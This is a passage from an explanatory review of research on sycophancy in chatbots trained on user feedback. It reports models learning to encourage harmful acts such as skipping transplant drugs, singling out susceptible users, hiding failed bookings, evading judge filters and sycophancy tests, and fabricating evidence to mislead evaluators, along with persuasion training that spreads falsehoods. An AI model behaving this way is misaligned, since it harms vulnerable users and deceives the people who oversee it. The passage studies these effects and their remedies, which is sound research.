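Before training, the model behaved well except in some cases of advice on actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. One simulated user with an organ transplant was wondering whether to skip a dose of the drug that prevents rejection. The trained model replied that one missed dose wouldn't make a huge difference, and it expressed delight when the user reported skipping the dose.

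The advice setting comes closest to the preference shifts described earlier, because the model gets higher ratings later in a conversation by changing what the user does. Williams and colleagues also tried planning over up to 10 steps, but training became unstable, and harm was not much greater than with one or two steps. They think better training methods would make such behaviour more effective, which is plausible but untested.

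In a 2024 version of the paper, Williams and colleagues reported similar behaviour in another family of open models, Google's Gemma 2, including a version with 27 billion parameters. The result is therefore not limited to one small model, although all of these models are far weaker than current commercial ones.

### Singling out susceptible users

In therapy conversations, many people would presumably prefer an uncomfortable truth to encouragement they know is bad for them. The researchers therefore ran versions of the experiment in which only some simulated users rewarded encouragement and the others rewarded sound advice. Even when 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learnt to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while responding normally to the rest.

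The model could tell users apart because, like many commercial assistants, it received a short profile of each one. In one demonstration, a restaurant owner admitted shouting at his staff and his wife and asked for help. The model offered to explore the causes of his anger when his profile described him as open to feedback. When the profile instead described him as believing the chatbot was infallible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should shout more.

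A model can learn this targeting without any notion of vulnerability. In a follow-up experiment, the profiles described susceptible users as fond of red and the others as fond of blue. The model learnt to target users by colour preference faster than by descriptions of their character. In harder versions there was no profile, and the model had to rely on subtle differences in what users wrote or on how they replied. In these versions, about 75% of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of its conversations with the others.

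In these follow-up experiments, half of the users were susceptible, which greatly reduces the evidence an assistant needs to target them. If encouraging a harmful wish gains as much in ratings from a susceptible user as it loses from anyone else, it raises the average rating only when the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. When half of users are susceptible, even a slight clue that a particular user is one of them is enough. When only 2% are, the clue has to be more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among the others. A profile that describes someone as gullible may well be that strong a clue, but a turn of phrase in one message probably isn't. The 2% result is therefore most worrying for assistants that keep detailed records of their users.

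### Why tests and filters missed the problem

Williams and colleagues expected standard tests to detect the harmful models, but they often did not. On one sycophancy test, where higher scores are worse, the original model scored 0.14. A model trained on therapy talk with only susceptible users scored 0.21, and one trained on politics scored 0.23. But the booking model, which lied to its users, also scored 0.14, and a therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users scored 0.13. On a second sycophancy test, none of the trained models scored worse than the original.

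This is unsurprising, because the tests ask general questions and don't include the kind of user the model has learnt to exploit. Reading a sample of real conversations would work better. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 100 has about an 87% chance of including at least one. Whoever reads the sample would still have to recognise the harm, which is easy when a chatbot recommends heroin but hard when it gently discourages someone from going to a concert.

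The researchers tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety data, including the HH-RLHF dataset, into the training. This did little to reduce harm in therapy talk, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. But it lowered the score on the sycophancy test to 0.06, so a developer relying on the test would have concluded that the model was safer than before this training began.

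The other remedy was a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, which removed harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from learning to claim false successes, but the model learnt to steer users away from booking instead. When the tool failed for a user who wanted a film festival pass, the model didn't mention the error. It agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a short film first. The user then had no failed booking to complain about, and the judge was less likely to remove the conversation.

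Filtering was also less effective than expected in therapy talk and politics, although the judge recognised most of the harmful conversations there. The model still learnt harmful behaviour from the borderline cases the judge let through, probably because the highest-rated ones leaned towards encouragement and repeated training took the model further in that direction than any single example went.

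Reading the model's reasoning may not help much either. In the 2024 version, Williams and colleagues let a trained model write private notes before it answered. The notes nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even though the model had not written such notes during training. A developer looking for an admission of bad intent would usually not have found one.

### How realistic are the simulated users?

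Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their set-up are unrealistic. The booking tool failed every time, and risky actions always turned out well. The susceptible users rewarded only encouragement. A real person who skips a transplant drug may end up in hospital, and someone in distress may leave without giving a rating. The researchers say that only experiments in real use could show whether such behaviour emerges and how often.

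The researchers argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback. Being few wouldn't protect those users. If they accounted for 2% of a company's million rated conversations, that would be 20,000 conversations, which is plenty to learn from. But the argument also depends on those users consistently rewarding harmful advice and being easy to recognise, and the simulation guaranteed both.

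Commercial training is also less narrowly focused on ratings. OpenAI combined thumbs-up ratings with signals for correctness and safety, whereas the models in these experiments were trained on simulated ratings alone, except in the tests of safety data and filtering. The experiments show what strong optimisation for gameable feedback can produce, but they don't measure how strongly any company optimises for it.

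While writing the paper, the researchers noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things came from some of the few companies publicly known to train on user feedback. This suggests that such training may contribute to the problem, but the cases are few, and nobody has compared these chatbots with similar ones trained in other ways.

### Wrong answers that convince real people

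Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the same mechanism on human evaluators. They trained language models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. For each task, people judged the model's responses to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without being told which version had produced them.

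They used three rewards. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on careful human judgements of such arguments and another on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because they had noticed that evaluators usually checked programs with two or three simple tests.

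In all three cases, evaluators accepted more of the model's answers after it was trained, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. The table gives the change in approval in percentage points. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
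|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, careful judgements | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Each judgement was a choice between right and wrong, so an evaluator who tossed a coin would be wrong half the time. In the first row, evaluators did worse than that after RLHF.

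After RLHF, the models were better at defending wrong answers. Earlier versions sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other, which exposed the error. The trained models argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. In one case, the model made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The programs the models wrote also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The version from before RLHF passed 58.3%, but its mistake was obvious, so it was easier to catch.

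Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations for the increase in evaluators' mistakes. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task with both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on the programs from after RLHF, so they were not getting lazier. The increase was also not limited to a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes after RLHF. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people much less often. The cause therefore seems to be the flaws in the reward rather than RLHF itself.

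The evaluators had little time, though. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Evaluators had three minutes, so they had to trust the model's quotations or search for a few key lines. An expert with a whole afternoon would surely do better. But Wen and colleagues point out that much of the feedback companies collect comes from anonymous users who may spend about a minute on it and, unlike these evaluators, get no bonus for correct judgements.

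The programming reward is less convincing as a model of RLHF because the researchers built in its weakness, though they showed that its scores matched human verdicts nearly as well as people's verdicts matched one another. The row for Arena votes is the most relevant to commercial chatbots, since Arena is a widely used source of feedback and nobody designed it to reward persuasive mistakes.

### Competing for sales, votes and engagement

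A company may also want its model to please an audience other than the user. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 people with different personalities, who commented on the messages and chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the majority's favourite, and in one version also trained it to predict the comments.

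They then compared each trained model with its original and had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content. The table gives the results for the models that also learnt from comments. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of contests against its original. The last two columns show the share of messages that contained misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for elections and social media).

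| Task and model | Gain in score | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

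The falsehoods were often small. A pitch for a watch case said it was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A post about a bombing put the death toll at 80, when the article said at least 78. The models produced such claims despite instructions to stay truthful. Populist language in campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

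The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it is. It pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain was measured in Llama and the rise in Qwen, which was trained by a different method. The abstract also reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is correct but amounts to about 3 more posts with disinformation in every 100.

Some of the changes are too small to mean much. If the sales test used all 1,024 products set aside for it, the number of Qwen's pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance. The rise in its social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much less likely to be chance.

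El and Zou argue that training models to succeed in these markets makes them less honest. Two rows of the table don't fit this pattern. Qwen's sales pitches became slightly less honest without selling noticeably better, while Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate. The falsehoods may therefore be a by-product of training on lively, specific messages rather than what won over the audience. To test this, researchers could remove the false claims from the winning messages and see whether those messages still win. They could also train a model on randomly chosen messages to see whether any further training makes it less careful.

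The evidence from real people covers only one task and one model. Participants saw pairs of sales pitches and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the simulated audience's figure. This is good evidence that the gain in appeal was real, but it doesn't show that the misleading pitches were the appealing ones or that anybody would have spent money.

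El and Zou also warn of a race to the bottom, in which competition pushes every company towards dishonesty. Their experiments show how one side can gain, but they leave out rivals who respond, customers who learn to distrust a brand, and regulators who fine it. Whether a race would follow is therefore an open question.

### When persuasion is the target

In the experiments so far, models misled people as a side effect of seeking approval. A political campaign might optimise for persuasion itself. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025, *Science*) measured how much more persuasive this makes models. Its three experiments had 76,977 participants and used 19 language models to argue about 707 political issues.

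Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. A 51% increase would turn a 10-point shift in someone's opinion into a shift of about 15 points. Larger models and arguments tailored to the individual made less difference. One of the training methods was best-of-N selection, in which the model generated several replies and a reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The most effective instructions were to fill replies with facts and evidence.

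Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. Models asked for many facts may run out of true ones. Making more claims could increase both persuasion and errors, so the result doesn't show that people found the false claims more persuasive than the true ones. But a campaign that measured only persuasion would have no reason to look for the errors.

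*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint from June 2026, reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

The researchers explain the advantage by speed and length, since a model can produce a long, detailed reply in the time a person takes to type a sentence. If that is the main reason, the advantage may depend heavily on the medium. A canvasser on a doorstep can use their voice, their face and the effort they made to come, which don't help much in a text chat. But political campaigns already send a lot of text, and a model can hold thousands of conversations at once.

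The donations are valuable evidence because they are behaviour, not just survey answers. But study participants have agreed to have the conversation and are usually paid for it, while most voters would ignore a campaign's chatbot. If a conversation moves opinion by 10 points but only one voter in 100 has one, the average shift across all voters is 0.1 points, even if the effect lasts until polling day. People also hear from the other side and from their friends, and may drift back to their earlier view.

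Studies can also understate the problem in ordinary use, where people may talk to the same assistant for months and nobody checks its claims. Because Wen and colleagues chose questions with known answers, they could count the mistakes their evaluators missed. A diner with a false booking will find out at the restaurant, but a user who accepts a wrong answer about a contract or a voting record may never learn it was wrong, and the company will receive only the user's positive rating.

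## What agreeable assistants do to beliefs and conduct

People ask chatbots many questions whose answers can't be looked up, such as whether they treated a friend unfairly. The chatbot hears only one side of the story, and the user may be hoping to be told they were right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI. To find out whether agreeable replies affect people, researchers have to give similar people more or less agreeable chatbots and compare their later beliefs and behaviour.

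### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. This is broader than agreeing with a claim. If a user says they did something wrong and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, the reply contradicts the user but still flatters them. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. The researchers used three sets of prompts:

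- *Requests for advice:* 3,027 personal questions, each with a reply from a newspaper columnist or a Reddit user for comparison. The human replies endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher on average.
- *Disputes:* 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.
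- *Harmful acts:* 6,560 statements about things like lying, breaking the law or hurting oneself. The models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is a gap in percentage points. On requests for advice, the human rate was 39%. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the counts for each model in a preprint with the same title, and the models' average there is about 87%. The models therefore endorsed users more than twice as often as people did, whereas a 49% relative increase would put them at only about 58%. The 49 may be the average of the gaps in the three sets, which were 48, 51 and 47 points. If so, the average assumes a human rate of zero for harmful acts, although the paper reports no human replies to those statements.

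These rates cover only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, and most replies did neither. The table pools the preprint's counts for requests for advice and includes all the replies.

| Who replied | Clearly approved | Clearly disapproved | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% |
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% |

The models approved about twice as often as people, but the bigger difference is that they hardly ever disapproved. Cheng and colleagues left out the middle group, "implicit approval" and "neutral", because human annotators often disagreed about it. Two annotators gave the same label 84% of the time when choosing between clear approval and clear disapproval, but only 49% of the time when they could also choose the middle labels. A reply that helps with a plan without commenting on it may seem like approval to one reader and not to another.

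The result for disputes is harder to interpret. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had condemned, so every disagreement with the forum counts as siding with the user, and a model that judged at random would side with the user about 50% of the time. Including posts where the forum had cleared the writer would help to distinguish sycophancy from random judgement, because a random model would condemn about half of those writers and a sycophantic one would condemn very few.

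### Advice after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

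In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with the agreeing version than with the disagreeing one. The scales run from 1 to 7, except the trust scales, which run from 0 to 7.

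| Outcome | Imagined dispute, style varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Live chat about a real dispute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
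| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. In the live chats, which are closest to ordinary use, people's belief that they were right was about 25% higher with the agreeing chatbot (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26 points), and their willingness to repair the conflict was about 10% lower (0.22 to 0.75 points).

Most of these outcomes are stated intentions. People rated how far they agreed that they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves, and nobody checked whether they later did. The closest measure of conduct was a message that participants in the imagined disputes wrote to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one. The difference is large, but it comes from an exploratory analysis,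 and participants knew that nobody would receive the message.

The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral comparison. Suppose people who had talked to nobody would have rated their belief that they were right at 5.0, and the agreeing chatbot raised this to 5.2 while the disagreeing one lowered it to 4.2. The difference would be about a full point, as in the live chats, but most of it would come from the disagreeing chatbot. Cheng and colleagues say they left out neutral replies because people often read them as approval. That is a reasonable concern, but without a neutral comparison, the experiments can't show how much harm the agreement did.

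It is also unclear whether the people in the live chats were wrong. The researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, such as not inviting a sibling to a small party, so that opinions could move either way. Someone who became more confident after discussing such a conflict may have been mistaken, or may have had little to apologise for.

The experiments give more convincing evidence about what fails to protect people. Participants who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who thought a person had, but the reply changed their judgement just as much. A machine-like tone didn't reduce the effect either. So labelling advice as AI-written or making a chatbot less friendly seems unlikely to help much.

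### Compared with no chatbot at all

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) supplies the missing comparison, though for a different kind of decision. The researchers gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as choosing investments, forecasting the stock market or sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly gave them no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic, and recorded their final choices.

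If a chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already favour, people with opposite leanings should move apart. Suppose people inclined to be generous would send a stranger \$6 on average and the others would send \$2. One might expect an ordinary sycophantic chatbot to widen this \$4 gap. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted a widening effect in these tasks.

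The gap instead narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations on average. It narrowed significantly in 10 of the 30 tasks and widened significantly in one. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot were also 0.12 standard deviations more accurate.

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. But an argument changes someone's mind only if it is new to them. If a chatbot gives eight arguments for a user's view and five against, and the user had already thought of the eight, only the five against are new. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly think the information in the advice outweighed its bias.

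Sycophancy still removed most of the benefit of the advice. The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 points more likely than the ordinary one to raise an argument that suited the user, and it narrowed the gap less. Its users ended up about as far apart as people with no chatbot, but the experiment found no clear sign that they were worse off than if they had not asked.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. According to Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, these conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. Conlon and Schwardmann add that the political part of the study covered four highly polarised issues, and that standard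 models had no effect on attitudes on those issues. The evidence for more extreme views therefore comes mainly from chatbots that researchers had made unusually agreeable.

The two larger studies got different results about what users want, perhaps because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with condemnation, and their participants preferred the agreeing chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann compared agreement with even more agreement, and their participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. People may like a chatbot that takes their side but dislike one that flatters them too much. If so, training on approval would eventually stop rewarding extra flattery, though perhaps only after the chatbot had become more agreeable than was good for its users.

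Conlon and Schwardmann's results may not carry over to quarrels. They found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, but few people's self-respect depends on a moral task like splitting money with a stranger. Each conversation was also a single consultation about a task the participant had just read. Someone who talks to a chatbot for weeks about a grievance or a theory of their own may hear few opposing arguments from anyone else.

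### How selected evidence misleads a careful user

A chatbot that selects evidence to suit a user can mislead them even if they reason perfectly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models such a user. A *Bayesian* updates beliefs by the rules of probability. The following example uses the probabilities from the paper's simulations.

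Suppose a woman wonders whether a supplement improves memory, and thinks it equally likely that it does or doesn't. In fact it doesn't work. A study has a 60% chance of a favourable result if the supplement works and a 40% chance if it doesn't. A favourable study should therefore multiply her odds that the supplement works by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$, and an unfavourable one should divide them by 1.5. After $f$ favourable and $u$ unfavourable studies, her odds are

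$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times 1.5^{\,f-u}$$

If a chatbot reports 25 studies chosen at random, about 10 will be favourable and 15 unfavourable. Her odds become $1.5^{-5} = 0.13$, a probability of about 12%, so she has moved towards the truth.

Now suppose the chatbot finds two real studies each time she asks and reports only one. It describes that study correctly, but because she keeps saying that she hopes the supplement works, it chooses a favourable study whenever it finds one. The chance that at least one of the two is favourable is $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. After 25 rounds she has seen about 16 favourable studies and 9 unfavourable ones. If she treats them as a random sample, her odds become $1.5^7 \approx 17$ to 1, and she is 94% sure that a useless supplement works.

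If she knew exactly how the chatbot chose, the same 25 reports would lead her to the opposite conclusion. She would see a favourable report 84% of the time if the supplement worked and 64% of the time if it didn't, so each one should multiply her odds by only 1.31. An unfavourable report would mean both studies had failed, which happens 16% of the time if the supplement works and 36% if it doesn't, so each one should multiply her odds by 0.44. Together, the 16 favourable and 9 unfavourable reports would leave her only about 5% sure that the supplement works.

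Real users don't know the selection rule, so Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who suspect sycophancy and have to estimate how much there is. The chatbot validated the user in some share of its replies and answered impartially in the rest. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each setting and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of a false claim.

This failure occurred in half the conversations when the chatbot could invent evidence, always validated the user, and the user trusted it. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made the failure less common, as did making the user suspicious. Even with both protections, it was significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot once at least 20% of replies were sycophantic. Suspicious users did worse with the truthful chatbot than with the one that could invent evidence, probably because selected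 facts leave fewer signs of bias than invented ones.

Some real people could resist a chatbot better than the ideal user simulated by Chandra and colleagues, who suggest that this user sets an upper limit on resistance. A person who ignores everything a chatbot says is a poor Bayesian, but the chatbot can't mislead them. Real people can also ask a friend or a doctor, or get bored and stop, and the simulated user can do none of these things. The simulations show that careful reasoning and accurate facts aren't enough to protect someone whose evidence all comes from one biased source, but they don't show how many people are in that position.

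### A game with a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths analyse a chatbot that produces examples to fit whatever hypothesis the user has just stated. They prove that the average belief across users stays where it began, while each user grows more certain. Suppose 100 people all think a true claim is 70% likely. After long conversations with the chatbot, about 70 of them will be nearly sure it is true and 30 nearly sure it is false. With unbiased evidence, nearly all 100 would have concluded that it is true.

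In an experiment to test this on people, 557 participants tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. The rule was that all three are even. Everyone started with 2, 4, 6. Many people's first guess in this sort of task is narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then showed participants two more sets. At each stage they stated their guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

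| How the chatbot chose its sets | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| At random from sets that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without special instructions had much the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" might see 8, 10, 12, which fits both that guess and the real rule, and become more confident without learning anything. Random sets of numbers would soon include one that did not go up by two.

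Flattery doesn't seem to have caused the problem. Batista and Griffiths instructed another version of the chatbot to praise people's thinking enthusiastically, and 11.8% of its users found the rule, more than with the ordinary chatbot, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Training a chatbot to flatter users less might therefore leave the more important bias in place.

The ordinary chatbot's behaviour may not come from training on approval. Batista and Griffiths mention that a model may continue the number game with 8, 10, 12 because that is the most obvious continuation, or because it takes the user's guess as a request for more examples. Participants also couldn't test their own sets of numbers, and the game lasted only about five minutes. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the chatbot could tell people things they hadn't considered, whereas in the number game it supplied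 only examples. This may be why an ordinary chatbot helped people in those tasks but hindered them in the game.

### Delusions and self-harm

In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Chandra and colleagues retell his case from the *New York Times*. They also report that the Human Line Project, which documents such cases, had recorded almost 300, and that press reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. AI companies faced five wrongful death lawsuits.

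Such cases deserve serious attention, especially where transcripts show a chatbot endorsing a delusion or recommending something dangerous, because that is stronger evidence than someone having used a chatbot before falling ill. But a lawsuit is an allegation, and a collection of cases doesn't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Some people would have become ill anyway, and early illness may itself lead someone to spend whole nights talking to a chatbot. The collection may also miss many cases, because people who are still deluded don't report themselves.

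The supplement example suggests why long conversations might be especially risky. The selected reports gave the user a surplus of about 7 favourable studies every 25 rounds. At that rate, someone who initially gave a strange belief a one-in-a-million chance of being true, but kept bringing it up, would need about 160 rounds to become 99% sure of it. That is a lot for one sitting but not for several weeks of daily use. It would presumably take more rounds in practice, because true evidence for a strange belief would be much scarcer than favourable studies of a supplement, unless the chatbot invented evidence.

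Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, but they continued to spiral. This matches the simulations with suspicious users, although two cases chosen by journalists can't show how often suspicion protects users.

Companies can search conversations for signs of crisis, and even a very small share of users showing them would be many people. Sam Altman has written that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users by February 2026, so 0.1% would have been 900,000 people a week.

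But such a rate would not show that the chatbot had caused the crises. People in distress look for someone to talk to, and a chatbot is free and available at any hour. If 0.1% of the general population would show the same signs in any given week, the rate among users would be no higher than normal. Automatic detection also makes mistakes. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000 would flag about 900,000 people a week even if none of them was in crisis. Nor would an unchanged rate show that the chatbot was harmless, since it could drive some people into crisis while helping as many others out of it.

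A company could get much better evidence from the A/B tests it already runs, because random assignment should put similar numbers of already unwell people in each group. If a million people used each version, and 1,000 in one group showed signs of crisis compared with 1,300 in the other, the difference would be far too large to be due to chance. OpenAI ran an A/B test of its flattering GPT-4o update, but it measured whether people liked the update. It could also have counted signs of crisis in that test with little extra work and without exposing anyone to more risk.

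None of the experiments described here recruited patients or followed people for months. To learn who is vulnerable, clinicians would have to record symptoms before heavy chatbot use begins and keep recording them afterwards. The experiments on quarrels and investments can't show who is vulnerable, because an effect that is small on average in healthy adults could still be severe for a few people.

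### Correction and comfort

A chatbot can also argue someone out of a false belief. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in *Science* by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Conlon and Schwardmann count it among the evidence that developers can engineer AI to persuade. The models trained for political persuasion, described earlier, are further evidence of this, but they became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Whether talking to a chatbot makes people's beliefs more or less accurate therefore depends in large part on what its developers have trained or instructed it to do.

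Agreement may be useful to some people. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found flattery irritating, but people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought out affirming replies for emotional support. Noshin and colleagues conclude that developers should adapt the amount of affirmation to the context instead of trying to eliminate it.

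That conclusion is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. The posts show that people valued the support, but they don't show that it made them better. One user on the same forum, who had health anxiety, said ChatGPT supplied illness statistics on request and left them stuck in the same cycle of worry. Someone in that state might well have given the reply a thumbs-up at the time. People who post about a chatbot are also unlikely to be typical of its users.

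Comfort is also easy to mistake for sycophancy. Telling a grieving man that his anger is understandable may be kind and true, while telling him that his sister is therefore to blame may be false. An automatic grader that checks for approval could easily count both statements as sycophancy.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found that none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceived the supposedly sycophantic replies, even though sycophancy means trying to win someone's favour. Researchers typically checked whether a model changed its answer after a prompt such as "Are you sure?", but a changed answer could also show ordinary unreliability. Batzner and colleagues recommend more modest terms, such as "agreeableness bias", for studies that don't involve people.

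The criticism was fair to the work reviewed, most of it from 2022 to 2024. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Conlon and Schwardmann address part of it because they measure effects on people. But both still rely mainly on language models to decide which replies were sycophantic, with human checks on a sample, and users may see the same replies differently. Research that Chandra and colleagues cite found that some people trusted a chatbot less once they noticed its flattery, while others accepted or even welcomed it. An average over both groups could hide a large effect on the people who welcomed it, who are also the most likely to keep using the chatbot.

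## From individual effects to society

An effect too small to notice in any one person can still matter if it reaches millions. Suppose a country has 50 million adults whose distrust of doctors follows a normal distribution, and those more than 2 standard deviations above the average refuse routine treatment. If everyone's distrust rises by 0.1 standard deviations, the share above the original threshold grows by about a quarter, from 2.3% to 2.9%, and roughly 300,000 more people refuse treatment. For comparison, switching on X's ranker moved political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations in the experiment described earlier.

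The example assumes that everyone moves by the same amount, in the same direction, and stays there. The table shows what happens under other assumptions, with changes measured in standard deviations.

| What happens to people's distrust | Average change | Share beyond the old line |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 | 2.3% |
| Everyone's rises by 0.1 | +0.1 | 2.9% |
| A random tenth of people rise by 1 | +0.1 | 3.6% |
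| A random half rise by 0.1 and the rest fall by 0.1 | 0 | 2.3% |
| Everyone moves 5% further from the average | 0 | 2.8% |

Opposite effects almost cancel out if their direction is unrelated to people's starting views. But if a system pushes people further the way they already lean, both extremes grow even though the average stays the same. An assistant that agreed with everyone might do this, although the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment brought people closer together.

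Effects can also fade, but a short-lived effect can still matter if it comes from a habit. If the rise of 0.1 halves every week and nothing renews it, the share beyond the line is back to about 2.3% within a month. But people who use a system every week may renew the effect each time. If each week's use adds 0.1, and half of the accumulated shift fades before the next use, the shift builds up to 0.2 and the share beyond the line to 3.6%.

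### What 1.5 million conversations contained

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often an assistant might mislead people in ordinary use. The researchers, from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. They call a person *disempowered* in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

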